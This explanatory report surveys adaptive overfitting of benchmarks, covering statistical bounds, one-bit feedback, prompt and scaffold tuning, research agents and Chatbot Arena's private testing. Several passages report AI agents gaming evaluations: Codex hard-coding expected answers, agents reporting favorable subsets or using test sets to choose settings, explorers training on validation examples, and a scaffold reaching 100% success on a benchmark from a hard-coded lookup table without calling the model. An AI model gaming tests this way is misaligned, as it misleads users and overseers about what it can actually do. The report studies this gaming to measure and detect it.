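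Tuning all the designs on the test set hardly changed their rankings. The rankings were identical on three benchmarks, and on the other two a single pair of neighbors swapped places. But this holds only if everyone tunes in the same way. On MRPC, the second-best design scored 87.1% when tuned on the test set, beating the best design's 86.2% when tuned on the validation set. Fregonara and colleagues therefore encourage researchers to disclose when they have tuned on the test set.

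They also compared the gains with the variation between runs. On CIFAR-10, MNIST-1D and MRPC, the average gain was smaller than one standard deviation for 20 of the 24 combinations of design and benchmark. On CIFAR-10, the scores varied by 0.21 to 0.29 points between runs, and sampling error on 11,040 test pictures would account for about 0.23. This standard is lenient because variation between runs averages out over many comparisons, while gains from tuning on the test set do not, since tuning never lowers a score.

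### Random search doesn't use feedback

The gain that Fregonara and colleagues call adaptive overfitting is closer to selection bias. They drew the 30 combinations at random and used the scores only to pick the winner. If 30 equally good models made unrelated mistakes, the best test score would be about two standard deviations too high by luck, or 0.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.7 on MRPC. The measured gains are smaller because some combinations really are better than others and the models make similar mistakes.

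A developer who combines earlier submissions according to their scores can overfit the test set more with the same number of attempts. On 750 two-choice questions, the size of the MRPC test, combining 30 lists of random guesses this way by majority vote produces an expected gap of about 6 points between test score and true accuracy. Ordinary developers don't combine submissions like this, but unlike random search, they use earlier scores to decide what to try next.

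Fregonara and colleagues describe random search as "a weak adaptive querier". They point to earlier work in which Bayesian optimization, a method that uses past scores to choose the next settings, substantially overfitted a validation set. They also repeated one experiment with 100 combinations and 10,000 test examples, again using random search, and 53% of runs still showed no gain. Data for a better test may already exist, since one of the collections of tuning runs in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) includes Bayesian optimization, with both a validation score and a separate test score for the settings it tried.

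Each run also covers a single search by one team, whereas on a real benchmark many teams build on one another's published results.

### Small tests, unrecorded attempts and private prizes

The reassuring results come mostly from large test sets. The smallest Kaggle competitions were among the outliers, and in the tuning experiment, 30 random attempts added 1 to 3 points on tests with 500 to 750 examples. The results also may not extend beyond classification. Roelofs and colleagues left out competitions that involved predicting a quantity, such as a price, and said that studying them would probably require individual predictions, which Kaggle's records don't include.

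Nobody knows how many times researchers have evaluated models on the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets, because they can do so on their own computers and they publish only some of the results. The theoretical limits depend on that number, so we can't compare them with the measured gap. Recht and colleagues also relied mainly on models whose code was public, so their results provide little evidence about models that developers never released.

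Kaggle records every submission, but its competitors have a strong reason not to overfit. The private set decides the prizes, so a competitor who raises the public score at the expense of real accuracy is likely to lose. A benchmark with only a public ranking gives developers the opposite incentive. Kaggle competitors can also study the private set's inputs, though not its labels. Roelofs and colleagues assumed that few competitors adapted their models to these inputs. Such adaptation could raise private scores too, which would hide some of the overfitting.

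The low gaps therefore come from developers who were mostly trying to build better models. They don't show that the gaps would stay low if someone tried to raise a score by any means, as Allouah and Duchi did with their prompt routers.

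## Why ordinary reuse does less harm than the worst case

The worst-case bounds allow for a developer who extracts as much information as possible from every score. Ordinary developers submit similar models, lose track of old results, and end up with methods they can explain in a page or two. For each of these habits, researchers have proved a theorem with a smaller margin. They also suggest that reuse does less harm when a test has many possible answers or when developers respond only to clear improvements.

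### Similar models

The union bound adds up the models' separate chances of a large gap. This overstates the risk if the models make nearly the same mistakes, because a test set that happens to be easy for one is then easy for all of them. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, modified the bound to allow for this. They single out one model and compare the others with it:

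P(some gap ≥ ε) ≤ P(gap_1 ≥ ε − t) + Σ P(gap_i ≥ ε and gap_1 < ε − t)

The sum covers the other k − 1 models, and each term is the chance that model i's gap exceeds model 1's by more than t. If the two models are right on exactly the same questions, the term is zero. With the best choice of t, the resulting bound is never worse than the ordinary union bound.

Mania and colleagues counted two models as agreeing on an image if both were right or both were wrong. In a collection of 66 ImageNet models, the average pair agreed on 85% of the images. Models with the same accuracies but unrelated mistakes would have agreed on 62%.

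They then asked how many models, all fixed in advance, they could score to within one percentage point at 95% confidence on a test set of 50,000 pictures. They assumed that every model had the collection's average accuracy, 75.6%. Using exact probabilities, the ordinary union bound allowed 257,397 models, and the similarity bound allowed about four times as many. With Hoeffding's inequality, the ordinary bound would allow only about 550, so using exact probabilities raises the limit far more than accounting for similarity does.

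A stronger assumption raises the number to about 100 million. It is that every model gets the easy pictures right, and that the models make mistakes independently on the hard ones. Given the measured accuracy and agreement, about 65% of the pictures would have to be easy, but all 66 models were right on only 27.8%. All 66 were wrong on another 4.7%, which would almost never happen if mistakes on hard pictures were independent. Mania and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption isn't exactly true, but they expect the real pattern of mistakes to allow even more models.

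Automated searches produce even more similar models. Mania and colleagues ran an adaptive search for good network designs on CIFAR-10. Twenty randomly chosen designs from the search averaged 96.8% accuracy and agreed on 97.5% of the pictures. With this much similarity, researchers could score about ten times as many fixed models on a test set.

For adaptive submissions, the theorem requires a small set of models to stand in for every model in the tree of possible submissions, so similarity among the submitted models isn't enough. If that set is small enough, the margin grows with the fourth root of k instead of its square root. In the running example, this would reduce the margin from 68 points to 34, but each model in the tree would have to agree with one of the stand-ins on all but about two questions in a million.

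The attack that mixes two good models shows why pairwise similarity isn't enough. In the earlier example, any two mixtures agree on about 90% of the questions, which is more than the ImageNet models do, but the majority vote still has a gap of 4.3 points. Depending on the scores, the developer could still end up with any of an enormous number of different votes.

### Developers who forget

The majority vote also requires the developer to remember how all 1,000 submissions scored. *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Zrnic and Hardt, 2019) studies developers who can't do this. It represents a developer's memory as a list of numbers that changes after each score, and the developer chooses the next model using only this list.

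A *progressive* developer gives old scores less and less weight. If two such developers have different memories and then see the same score, the distance between their memories shrinks to at most λ < 1 times what it was. Zrnic and Hardt also assume that memory has limited precision, as when a person remembers only the first few digits of a result. So after both developers see the same scores for enough rounds, their memories are exactly the same, whatever came before. The next model then depends only on the last r scores, where r doesn't grow with the number of submissions.

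On n questions, r exact scores can take at most (n+1)^r combinations of values. Applying the union bound to these combinations at each of the k submissions gives

P(some |gap| > ε) ≤ 2k·(n+1)^r·exp(−2nε²)

The margin grows roughly as √(r·ln n/2n), and k adds only a logarithmic term. Suppose memory is precise to 0.01 and changing a score changes the memory by at most the same amount. If λ is 0.5, only the last eight scores matter, and the margin in the running example is 6.5 points, rising to only 6.8 after a million submissions. If λ is 0.9, the last 66 scores matter and the margin is 18 points. If λ is 0.99, the margin is 65 points, nearly as large as for a developer with perfect memory.

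Zrnic and Hardt also consider *conservative* developers, who become less and less sensitive to new scores, so only the early scores matter. This can happen when early results settle the direction of a project. Gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, behaves this way if its steps get smaller over time. The theorem for this case assumes that the organizer adds noise to the scores, which ordinary leaderboards don't do.

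These guarantees fail if the developer can keep the old scores somewhere else. With unlimited precision, a developer can store the whole history in the digits of a single number, where old digits move further to the right but never disappear. Showing the developer only the latest model and its score doesn't prevent this, because the developer can hide a record of earlier scores inside each new model. In practice, a lab notebook or a table of past results also preserves the old scores.

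### Methods that fit in a short description

In *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, Arora and Zhang (2021) objected that nobody can really test whether researchers have short memories, and that it is difficult to verify the assumption that mistakes on hard pictures are independent. They instead count the bits needed to explain a published method to an imaginary expert referee who knows nothing discovered since the test set was created.

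The referee's knowledge can't depend on the test set, so the set of models the referee could build from a description of at most b bits was fixed before the organizer drew the questions. That set contains fewer than 2^(b+1) models. Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound then give a margin of roughly √(b·ln 2/2n), regardless of how many submissions led to the method.

The description can leave out a network's millions of weights, because the referee trains a new network from a different random start. It can also use any term from before the test set existed. For ImageNet's 2012 test, "train with momentum 0.9" is enough, because researchers already understood momentum. But the description must use about 100 bits to define batch normalization, a later technique that may have become popular because it improved ImageNet scores.

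Arora and Zhang wrote descriptions of two well-known ImageNet models and used a version of the bound that is tighter for accurate models. The table shows top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right category is among the model's five best guesses. The population scores are lower limits at 95% confidence.

| Model | Test score | Population score, shortest description | Population score, longest description |
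|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 95.5% | 92.6% (426 bits) | 90.5% (1,032 bits) |
| DenseNet-264 | 94.7% | 91.9% (362 bits) | 89.7% (980 bits) |

The shortest descriptions assume the referee already knows AlexNet, whose developers designed it using an earlier version of the data. They also count each English character as one bit. The longest descriptions explain everything from the start and count each word as ten bits.

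Even 1,032 bits is no more information than 66 exact scores on 50,000 pictures could contain, and researchers had used those pictures in tens of thousands of papers. But the bound still permits gaps of 3 to 5 points. It also depends on the vocabulary and bit-counting rules that Arora and Zhang chose years after 2012, although the proof requires these choices to be independent of the test set.

A description of this length can also contain harmful information if the test set is small. A referee who already has 1,000 lists of random guesses can reconstruct their majority vote from 1,000 bits, using one bit per list to decide whether to invert it. On 10,000 questions, a 1,000-bit description allows a gap of up to 19 points, and the majority vote produces a gap of 10.

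### Research agents and 32-token prompts

In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, published in June 2026, Bertran, Roth and Wu used a language model as the referee. Unlike a human researcher, who can't forget what they have learned from a benchmark, a newly started AI agent knows about an earlier agent's experiments only if someone describes them in the prompt.

The researchers used agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus on eight datasets. The tasks included predicting income from census records, classifying CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, and training a small language model. One agent, the explorer, repeatedly edited a training program, trained a model and received its score on a hidden validation set, which plays the role of a leaderboard's test set. The researchers gave the explorer neutral instructions to try a range of approaches and let the score decide. They also measured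 each new best model on a reserved sample. On all eight datasets, the two scores stayed close, even though some explorers made several hundred attempts.

Whenever an explorer reached a new best score, another agent read its records and summarized the method in at most 64 tokens (words or pieces of words), and again in at most 32. A new agent, the reproducer, then had to build the model from the summary and the training data. It had no access to the validation set or the explorer's code or records.

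The reproducer came within 5% of the explorer's validation score, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases with 32 tokens, and again in 38 with 64 tokens. The three failures were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. In one language-model experiment, a method with about 30 non-standard settings still worked when compressed to 16 tokens, but results got much worse at eight. When the researchers left the summary blank on six of the datasets, the reproducer did only about as well as the explorer's first attempt, so the summaries contained information it needed.

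However, the 5% criterion could miss a gap of several points. If the explorer scored 94%, a reproducer could score 4.5 points lower and still pass.

The mathematical guarantee is weaker still. If the agents' vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, a 32-token prompt can contain about 530 bits, which gives a margin of 14 points on 10,000 questions. Bertran and colleagues note that this count is pessimistic because it treats every token string as equally likely, whereas real summaries use a narrow technical shorthand.

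The guarantee also covers only the reproduced model. The explorer's original model may have details that the summary left out, and some of them may fit the validation set by chance. Similar scores for the two models would suggest that such details contributed little, but they wouldn't bound the original model's gap.

The reproducer also knows more than Arora and Zhang's referee. Claude has learned from years of research that used CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and it may have seen some of the test images' labels in training. Because the researchers randomly split each dataset's standard evaluation examples into the validation set and the reserved sample, any overfitting that Claude inherited from published work would raise both scores equally. The experiment therefore measures only the overfitting that an explorer adds during its own search.

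### One bit per submission

Bertran and colleagues also repeated the search with their one-bit version of the Ladder, which told the explorer only whether each model had beaten the best score so far. On all eight datasets, the final models did as well as or slightly better on the reserved sample than those of explorers that saw full scores. The researchers suggest the agents mostly chose between very different methods, so a yes or no was enough to show which was better.

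*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) found something similar when it gave six kinds of research agent 100 attempts at each of 18 machine-learning tasks, with three runs per task. A simple agent that kept a change only if it improved the validation score did almost as well on a hidden test as the best agent, which used a complex tree search. The simple agent improved on the starting program by an average of 19.2% of the range between the worst and best possible scores, and the best agent by 19.3%. But the simple agent still saw the numerical scores and may have used them to decide what to try next.

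One-bit feedback gives a guarantee for the explorer's own models. Suppose the organizer allows k submissions and stops after J improvements, with both limits fixed in advance. The first submission always counts as an improvement. To identify the model that made the j-th improvement, we need to know only which of the later k − 1 submissions made improvements 2 through j. There are C(k−1, j−1) possibilities, and each determines one model that anyone could have worked out before the organizer drew the questions.

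We can divide the permitted 5% chance of error equally among the J improvements. Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound then give the margin for the j-th improvement:

ε_j = √(ln(2J·C(k−1, j−1)/0.05)/2n)

The experiments allowed 50 submissions and seven improvements, and their smallest validation sets had 5,000 examples. The table compares this case with the running example, which has a limit of ten improvements.

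| Improvement | 50 submissions, 5,000 questions | 1,000 submissions, 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2.4 points | 1.7 points |
| 4th | 3.9 points | 3.5 points |
| 7th | 4.7 points | 4.5 points |
| 10th | not allowed | 5.3 points |

By comparison, the margin is 68 points for 1,000 exact scores and 19 points for 1,000 unrestricted yes-or-no answers. The limit on improvements accounts for most of the remaining difference, because it rules out nearly all sequences of answers.

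The guarantee covers only the models that set a new best score. The organizer also has to keep the numerical scores secret until the search ends, because a developer who sees them has many more possible next steps.

For the five classification datasets, the researchers replaced Hoeffding's inequality with a bound that is tighter for accurate models, which gave margins of 0.6 to 2.5 points. Validation and reserved scores differed by 0.0 to 1.9 points, always within the margins. In some runs, the intervals for early and late models didn't overlap, which showed that the agent had made real progress.

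### Agents told to overfit

If a high score comes from fitting the validation set, a reproducer with only a short summary shouldn't be able to match it. To test this, Bertran and colleagues told explorers to maximize validation performance by any means and gave them the validation examples with their answers. On some tasks they also made overfitting easier by using much smaller validation sets, such as 200 pictures for CIFAR-10, or adding wrong labels.

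The explorers soon began training on the validation examples. The researchers checked 102 models that had set a new best score and counted 38 as overfitted, because their validation results were more than 10% better than their results on the reserved sample. The researchers then gave reproducers 128-token summaries and flagged a model if its validation result was more than 5% better than the reproducer's. This test flagged all 38 overfitted models (100% sensitivity) and wrongly flagged six of the other 64 (91% specificity).

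This is strong evidence that the method detects agents that train on the answers, but in this report's terms that is contamination, not adaptive overfitting. The reproducer had no validation examples to train on, so it would have failed to match those scores even with a much longer summary. The experiment doesn't show how well the method detects an agent that overfits using only scores. At an accuracy of 80%, the 5% threshold would also miss any overfitting of less than 4 points.

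### When agents submit thousands of models

Forgetting is the explanation least likely to apply to automated agents. Bertran and colleagues' explorers recorded every result in a table and logged their reasoning after each attempt. The best agent in *FML-bench* also kept a journal of its experiments. An agent can reread all of these records before every submission, so old scores need not lose influence.

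Models should stay similar as long as agents make small changes to good ones, and the designs from the automated search on CIFAR-10 were more alike than the 66 ImageNet models. But agents also combine models. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent from Meta that enters past Kaggle competitions and creates some candidates by merging two earlier ones, favoring those with the best scores. If an agent merges many models this way, its search begins to resemble the majority-vote attack.

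*AIRA2* also offers evidence about long searches. In earlier work, choosing final entries by test score instead of validation score would have raised the share of agents' runs that won medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. This gap looked like overfitting to the validation set, although choosing by test score also benefits from luck on the test set. Hambardzumyan and colleagues used the same data split for every candidate, hid the labels, and chose the final entry using separate examples. With these changes and other improvements to the agent, its average percentile rank rose from 81.5 after 24 hours to 83.1 after 72. They concluded that the earlier gap came from noisy evaluation, such as programming errors and lucky data splits, and not from memorizing the data. But the separate examples protect the final choice from overfitting during the search, so the result doesn't show that one validation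 set would be enough.

The bound for short descriptions doesn't depend on the number of submissions, so it can still apply after a million attempts. It requires only that the winning method have a short description, which an organizer can check by asking a new agent to reproduce the method from that description. A method that combines hundreds of models with weights based on their scores would need a much longer description.

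One-bit feedback is the only one of these protections an organizer can enforce without knowing how the agent works. With ten improvements on 10,000 questions, the margin rises from 5.3 points for 1,000 submissions to 7.7 for a million. Allouah and Duchi showed that responding only to improvements protects less when a leaderboard has several criteria.

The agents' instructions may matter as much as the number of submissions. In Bertran and colleagues' experiments, the agents that saw only scores had neutral instructions, and those told to win at all costs could also see the answers. An agent that sees only scores but is told to win at all costs would be a closer test of adaptive overfitting.

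## Language-model leaderboards and the labs that tune against them

Between two releases of a language model, a lab may save many checkpoints (copies of the model at different stages of training), change the training data, rewrite the prompts and rebuild the scaffold (the program that gives the model its tools and instructions). The lab can use benchmark scores to guide all of these choices. The bound that applies to the final score depends on how the lab used the benchmark questions during development, but outsiders usually see only the score.

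| What the lab does | Test questions | What limits the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Scores a finished model on a new benchmark | Fresh | Hoeffding's inequality |
| Picks the best of several checkpoints saved on a schedule | Reused, models fixed in advance | Union bound |
| Changes the data, prompt or scaffold after each score | Reused adaptively | Count of possible transcripts |
| Lets an agent read the questions while it edits the scaffold | Seen | No bound based on scores |
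| Trains on the questions or close copies of them | Seen in training | No bound based on scores |
| Collects new human votes for each version | Fresh | Hoeffding's inequality for each version, union bound for the best |

Suppose a lab saves 50 checkpoints and scores them all on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. The union bound gives 95% confidence that every score is within 13.9 points of the checkpoint's true accuracy. If the checkpoints agree on all but 40 questions, and each has an independent 50% chance of answering each of those correctly, the best score will be about 3.6 points too high on average. If the lab instead looks at each score before deciding how to train the next model, a union bound over all possible sequences of earlier scores gives a margin of 36 points after ten models.

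Once an agent or a training run has had access to the test questions, limiting what the scores reveal no longer helps. Bounds that cover every model in a fixed class, or every method with a short description, still hold, but they are far too wide to be useful on a test of a few hundred questions.

### Small benchmarks and paired comparisons

Even a model that nobody tuned has an uncertain score on a small benchmark. For one fixed model, Hoeffding's margin is 9.7 points on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond and 4.3 points on HLE-Diamond, a 1,000-question selection from Humanity's Last Exam, which tests expert knowledge in many fields. The normal approximation gives a narrower margin for accurate models, such as 4.2 points for a model that scores 90% on GPQA Diamond and 2.8 points for one that scores 70% on HLE-Diamond. Running the model several times averages out the randomness in its answers,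 but not the randomness in which questions the benchmark contains.

Comparing two models question by question, as the parameter-free Ladder does, is often more precise than measuring either one alone. Suppose model A gets 700 of 1,000 questions right and model B gets 670. If the scores came from separate tests, the standard error of the 3-point difference would be about 2.1 points, so A's lead could easily be luck. But suppose A alone is right on 70 questions, B alone is right on 40, and they are both right or both wrong on the other 890. Those 890 questions don't affect the difference, however easy or hard they are. The standard error is then

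√((u − d²)/n)

where u is the share of questions on which exactly one model is right (0.11) and d is the difference in accuracy (0.03). This gives 1.0 point, so A's lead is nearly three standard errors.

The gain in precision comes from the models making similar mistakes. If their mistakes were unrelated, exactly one model would be right on about 432 questions, and the standard error would be 2.1 points again. Pairing can't correct for tuning. If A's developers chose it for its score on these questions and B's developers did not, the difference between the two models' scores includes A's selection bias.

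### The best of many prompts

Developers can raise a model's score without retraining it by trying many prompts and reporting the best result. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, call the resulting overstatement the winner's curse. They argue that a user needs a different number, which is the accuracy to expect on new questions from running the whole search and using the prompt it returns. Their method, SIREN, estimates something close to this:

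1. Finish the search and freeze a shortlist of prompts.
2. Take a pool of questions that the search didn't use, and split it randomly in half.
3. Score every prompt on one half, and give the better ones more weight.
4. Compute the weighted average of the prompts' scores on the other half.
5. Repeat with new splits, and average the results.

SIREN computes a confidence interval by randomly reweighting the questions many times. The interval accounts for noise in the held-out scores and for the effect of noise on the prompts' weights.

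Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on the math and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They used eleven open-weight models and four search budgets, and searched for prompts with either random search or DSPy, a tool that optimizes prompts automatically. They compared SIREN with two ways of reporting a single winner. The first reports the best prompt's score on the same questions used to pick it. The second picks the winner on half the questions, scores it on the other half, and averages over repeated splits. The table shows each estimate's average distance from a reference value, in percentage points.

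| Subject and search | Winner, same questions | Winner, repeated splits | SIREN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math, random search | +3.06 | +2.25 | −0.01 |
| Math, DSPy | +1.43 | +0.67 | −0.05 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +1.17 | +0.08 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | +0.08 | −0.20 |

The reference value favors SIREN because it uses SIREN's own weights. With the experiment's settings, a prompt that scores 10 points higher than another gets only about 11% more weight, so the reference is close to the average accuracy of the whole shortlist. The best prompt may beat it simply by being better. The difference between the two winner columns is a better measure of the winner's curse. It is 0.7 to 0.9 points, and part of that comes from picking the winner with only half as many questions.

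The choice of reference can also change whether tuning appears to help a model. With its default prompt, Yi-1.5 got about 19.6% of the math questions right. After one of the DSPy searches, the best prompt scored 21.4%, while SIREN's estimate was 19.3%, which suggests that tuning made the model slightly worse. But when the best prompt was chosen on half the questions, it averaged 21.1% on the other half, so a developer who deploys only that prompt would probably gain from the search.

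SIREN's guarantee requires both the frozen shortlist and the separate pool of questions. As with *CELEUS*, the guarantee no longer applies if developers respond to the result and reuse the pool.

### Scaffolds that fit their test tasks

In several recent systems, an agent tunes the scaffold automatically. It reads records of a language model's attempts at a set of tasks and edits the scaffold to improve the score. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, examined where the gains come from. They disabled the benchmark-specific shortcuts they found and gave the original scaffold as much computing time as the tuned one. In the 21 experiments with a statistically significant gain, overfitting accounted for an average of 54% of the gain and extra computing for 14%.

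Some of the shortcuts were blatant. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, one scaffold reached a 100% success rate without calling the language model. Its 503 lines of code included a table of where to look for 47 kinds of object. On a math benchmark, different tuning systems found that the same answer choice was often correct.

In five of the 21 experiments, the tuned scaffold did worse than the original on held-out tasks. Two of the five were on SWE-bench Verified, where the search for shortcuts had found no overfitting. Either the search missed some overfitting, or the held-out results were noisy.

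The editing agent in Ding and colleagues' study could read the tasks and didn't have to infer anything from scores, so most of what they found is not adaptive overfitting in the strict sense. In *RRSI*, Xia, Han and colleagues (2026) describe scaffold tuning as adaptive reuse of a finite set of tasks, citing Dwork and colleagues' work on the subject. Their system limits how many changes the agent can make at once and rejects edits that mention names or answers from the tasks. It also reruns the unchanged scaffold to measure how much scores vary by chance.

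With these limits, tuning on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 raised the score by 6.0 points on that benchmark and by 1.8 points on SWE-bench Verified. The difference between the two gains combines overfitting with the effect of moving to a different kind of programming task. Xia and colleagues made a cleaner comparison on a legal benchmark by holding back 40 of its tasks. The score rose by 1.1 points on the 120 tasks used for tuning and by 2.3 points on the other 40, which shows no sign of overfitting, although 40 tasks are too few to rule it out. Four earlier tuning systems performed similarly on the held-out legal tasks but fell behind on other benchmarks, so they may have fitted the type of task more than the particular examples.

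Other evidence is mixed. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), an agent that repeatedly rewrote itself also improved on benchmarks it hadn't used for selection. Some of its largest gains were in weather forecasting, a subject absent from the selection tasks. But *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) reports that GEPA, a tool that tunes agents, produced strong gains on an initial set of tasks and weak or negative gains after new tasks arrived.

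### Research agents and hidden answers

Agents that develop machine-learning models may hard-code the expected answers if they can see them. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, Askarbekuly, Al Mdfaa and colleagues (2026) asked two coding agents to write a program that identifies Quran verses in noisy transcripts of recitation. At first, the agents could see the expected answers. OpenAI's Codex hard-coded between 19 and 41 verse numbers in each of its three runs, while Anthropic's Claude Code hard-coded none. Codex's error score was about a tenth of Claude Code's.

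The researchers then removed the expected answers from the failure reports, added a held-out test set, told the agents about it, and isolated the runs from one another. The memorization stopped, and Codex still had the lower average error on the held-out set for the main task. Because the researchers made all four changes at once, we can't tell which mattered most.

*Automating ML for Science* (Zhong, Li et al., 2026) reports a similar contrast on a larger scale. In a pilot study, agents received the original code and data of published scientific benchmarks. They gamed the evaluation on 5 of 12 tasks, for example by reporting results on a favorable subset or using the test set to choose settings. In the main study, agents received only training and validation data, and a separate agent ran the final models on a hidden test set. The auditors flagged no gaming, and on each of the 20 benchmarks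 at least one of the four agents beat the best published result.

These gains are real improvements on test data the agents never saw. They don't measure the gap between validation and test scores, since an agent's validation score could have risen twice as much. Picking the best of four agents for each benchmark adds some selection bias, but this doesn't affect the average gain of a single agent, which was 10.4% for Claude Opus.

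Hambardzumyan and colleagues' study of Kaggle agents offers more direct evidence about the gap. When agents used their own data splits and reported their own scores, their average percentile rank stayed at about 57 between 24 and 72 hours. With a fixed, hidden evaluation, it rose from 71.8 to 76.0. Choosing the final entry by its score on the set that had guided the search worked almost as well as choosing by its score on a set the search had never used. If the agents had been fitting the search set closely, its scores should have been a noticeably worse guide. The researchers still expect that overfitting could become a problem when agents have more computing power.

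### Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks models by visitors' votes rather than by scores on a fixed test set. Visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into ratings, allowing for the strength of each opponent. A 100-point lead over another model corresponds to beating it about 64% of the time.

New votes are fresh examples, so a lab can build each version in response to earlier ratings without creating drift. The problem arises when a lab tests many versions and the public sees only the best rating.

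Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found 27 private Meta models on Arena in the month before the company released Llama 4. Their sample of battles, collected between January and March 2025, also included ten private models from Google and none from academic labs. Several of them worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They also simulated a lab that tests many versions of a model and publishes the best. The main text reports a gain of about 50 points from 20 versions, but a summary in the same paper gives about 100 points from ten.

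They also ran live tests, in which two identical copies of a Cohere model received ratings of 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model received 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulated gains depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the ratings vary. It put the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the effect disappears as new votes arrive. It also pointed out that the ratings of the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals.

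That is true, but selection bias comes from this kind of random variation. Each copy's rating had a standard error of about 11 points, so the higher of the two ratings is about 6 points too high on average. The 38-point difference between the two versions of the larger model is about twice its standard error, so some of it may be a real difference in quality. If so, publishing the better version is partly fair, as the operators argued when they said that a good benchmark should help labs find their best model.

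### The bias for 27 versions

If 27 versions are equally good and their ratings are independent, the highest rating is, on average, about two standard errors above the true value. Against evenly matched opponents and without ties, the standard error of a rating is roughly 347/√v points after v votes. This is 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000, so the highest rating has an expected bias of 22 points after 1,000 votes and 13 after 3,000. For 50 versions and 3,000 votes, the same calculation gives 14 points, close to the operators' estimate of 11. The bias is smaller if some versions are better than others.

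Rating the winner only on new votes removes the bias, because the lab chose the winner before anyone cast them. Suppose all 27 versions have a true rating of 1,200 and the winner scored 1,213 after 3,000 votes. Its expected rating from new votes is 1,200. If the leaderboard combines 2,000 new votes with the 3,000 old ones, about 8 of the 13 extra points remain. The combined rating approaches the true one only when new votes greatly outnumber the old.

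A reader who knows how many versions the lab tested can also allow for the selection. If each version received 3,000 votes, Hoeffding's margin for a win rate is 2.5 percentage points for a single version and 3.4 points if it must hold for all 27 at once.

### Arena's rules before and after the dispute

The operators said that their rules for private testing had been public since March 2024. The original policy from LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran Arena, did describe how a lab could test an unreleased model anonymously and receive the result privately. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* later stated explicitly that labs may test several versions.

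The operators also said at first that labs could not simply report their highest score, because Arena publishes a score only for the model a lab releases. The programmer Simon Willison objected that this missed the paper's point. A lab that sees all the private scores can release the model with the highest one.

In response to the paper, the operators promised that if a lab had tested more than ten versions in parallel, they would label its model's rating "provisional" until it had 2,000 new votes. By April 2026, the rule covered every model that a lab had tested anonymously before release. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* says such ratings remain "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive, but doesn't state how many. Labs can still test as many versions as Arena has room for, and the results for unreleased models stay private. Singh and colleagues had recommended publishing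 every result and limiting how many versions a lab can test at once, for example to three.

New votes can't correct for a lab submitting a different model from the one it releases. Meta's Llama 4 entry was an experimental version customized to appeal to human voters. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena's operators said Meta should have made this clearer, and they added the public version to the leaderboard.

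New votes also don't show whether a model has improved at anything else. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, which labs can use for training. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test designed to resemble Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. The operators replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as the judge, so it doesn't show what human voters would prefer. If the gain did carry over to Arena, new voters would also like the model better, so its population score would really have increased. Concentration inequalities therefore can't be used to detect this kind of narrow training.

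### Private benchmarks and saturation

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied saturation in 60 language-model benchmarks, defining *saturation* as the loss of the ability to tell the best models apart. They rated 29 as highly saturated and found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks. Hiding the questions might be expected to help if tuning against known questions were the main cause. They advise benchmark creators not to rely on secrecy alone.

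However, only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Four picked at random would include no highly saturated ones about 6% of the time, so even finding none in the private group would have been weak evidence that secrecy helps.

A benchmark can also saturate without a gap between its scores and scores on fresh questions. The leading models may have similar scores because they have all mastered the task, because the test is too small to separate them, or because labs have overfitted to it. The study has no scores on fresh questions from the same sources, so it can't be used to distinguish these explanations. Similar results for public and private benchmarks don't rule out adaptive overfitting either, since labs can overfit to a test using only their scores, without seeing the questions.

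Akhtar and colleagues also use an unusual measure of saturation. They replace the number of questions with its square root when calculating standard errors, to keep very large benchmarks from dominating. A benchmark with 1,000 questions can therefore count as highly saturated even if its top and fifth-best models, at around 90% accuracy, are 4.5 points apart. That difference is more than three standard errors by the ordinary formula for separate tests.

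The share of benchmarks that were saturated rose from 42.9% among those less than two years old to 54.5% among those over five, but the trend was not statistically significant. Akhtar and colleagues think repeated optimization against the same test is a likely reason, but acknowledge that their data don't identify the cause.

### Overfitting or narrow training

One view is that labs overfit benchmarks because they evaluate many versions on the same few hundred questions, have strong commercial reasons to come first, and can choose which results to publish. Singh and colleagues concluded that private testing and unequal access to data lead labs to overfit to Arena instead of improving their models. The scaffold experiments show that an automated search will exploit a benchmark's quirks if it can. Labs also report results on many benchmarks at once, and Allouah and Duchi's attack with prompt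 routers showed that detailed scores make a leaderboard easier to exploit.

The other view is that contamination and narrow training explain most inflated scores. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that results on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflected whether a model had seen the benchmark's code repositories in training. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* cites IFBench, where models trained to follow a small set of instructions did poorly on new ones. The gaps were small in the main experiments of *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, where agents could see only scores.

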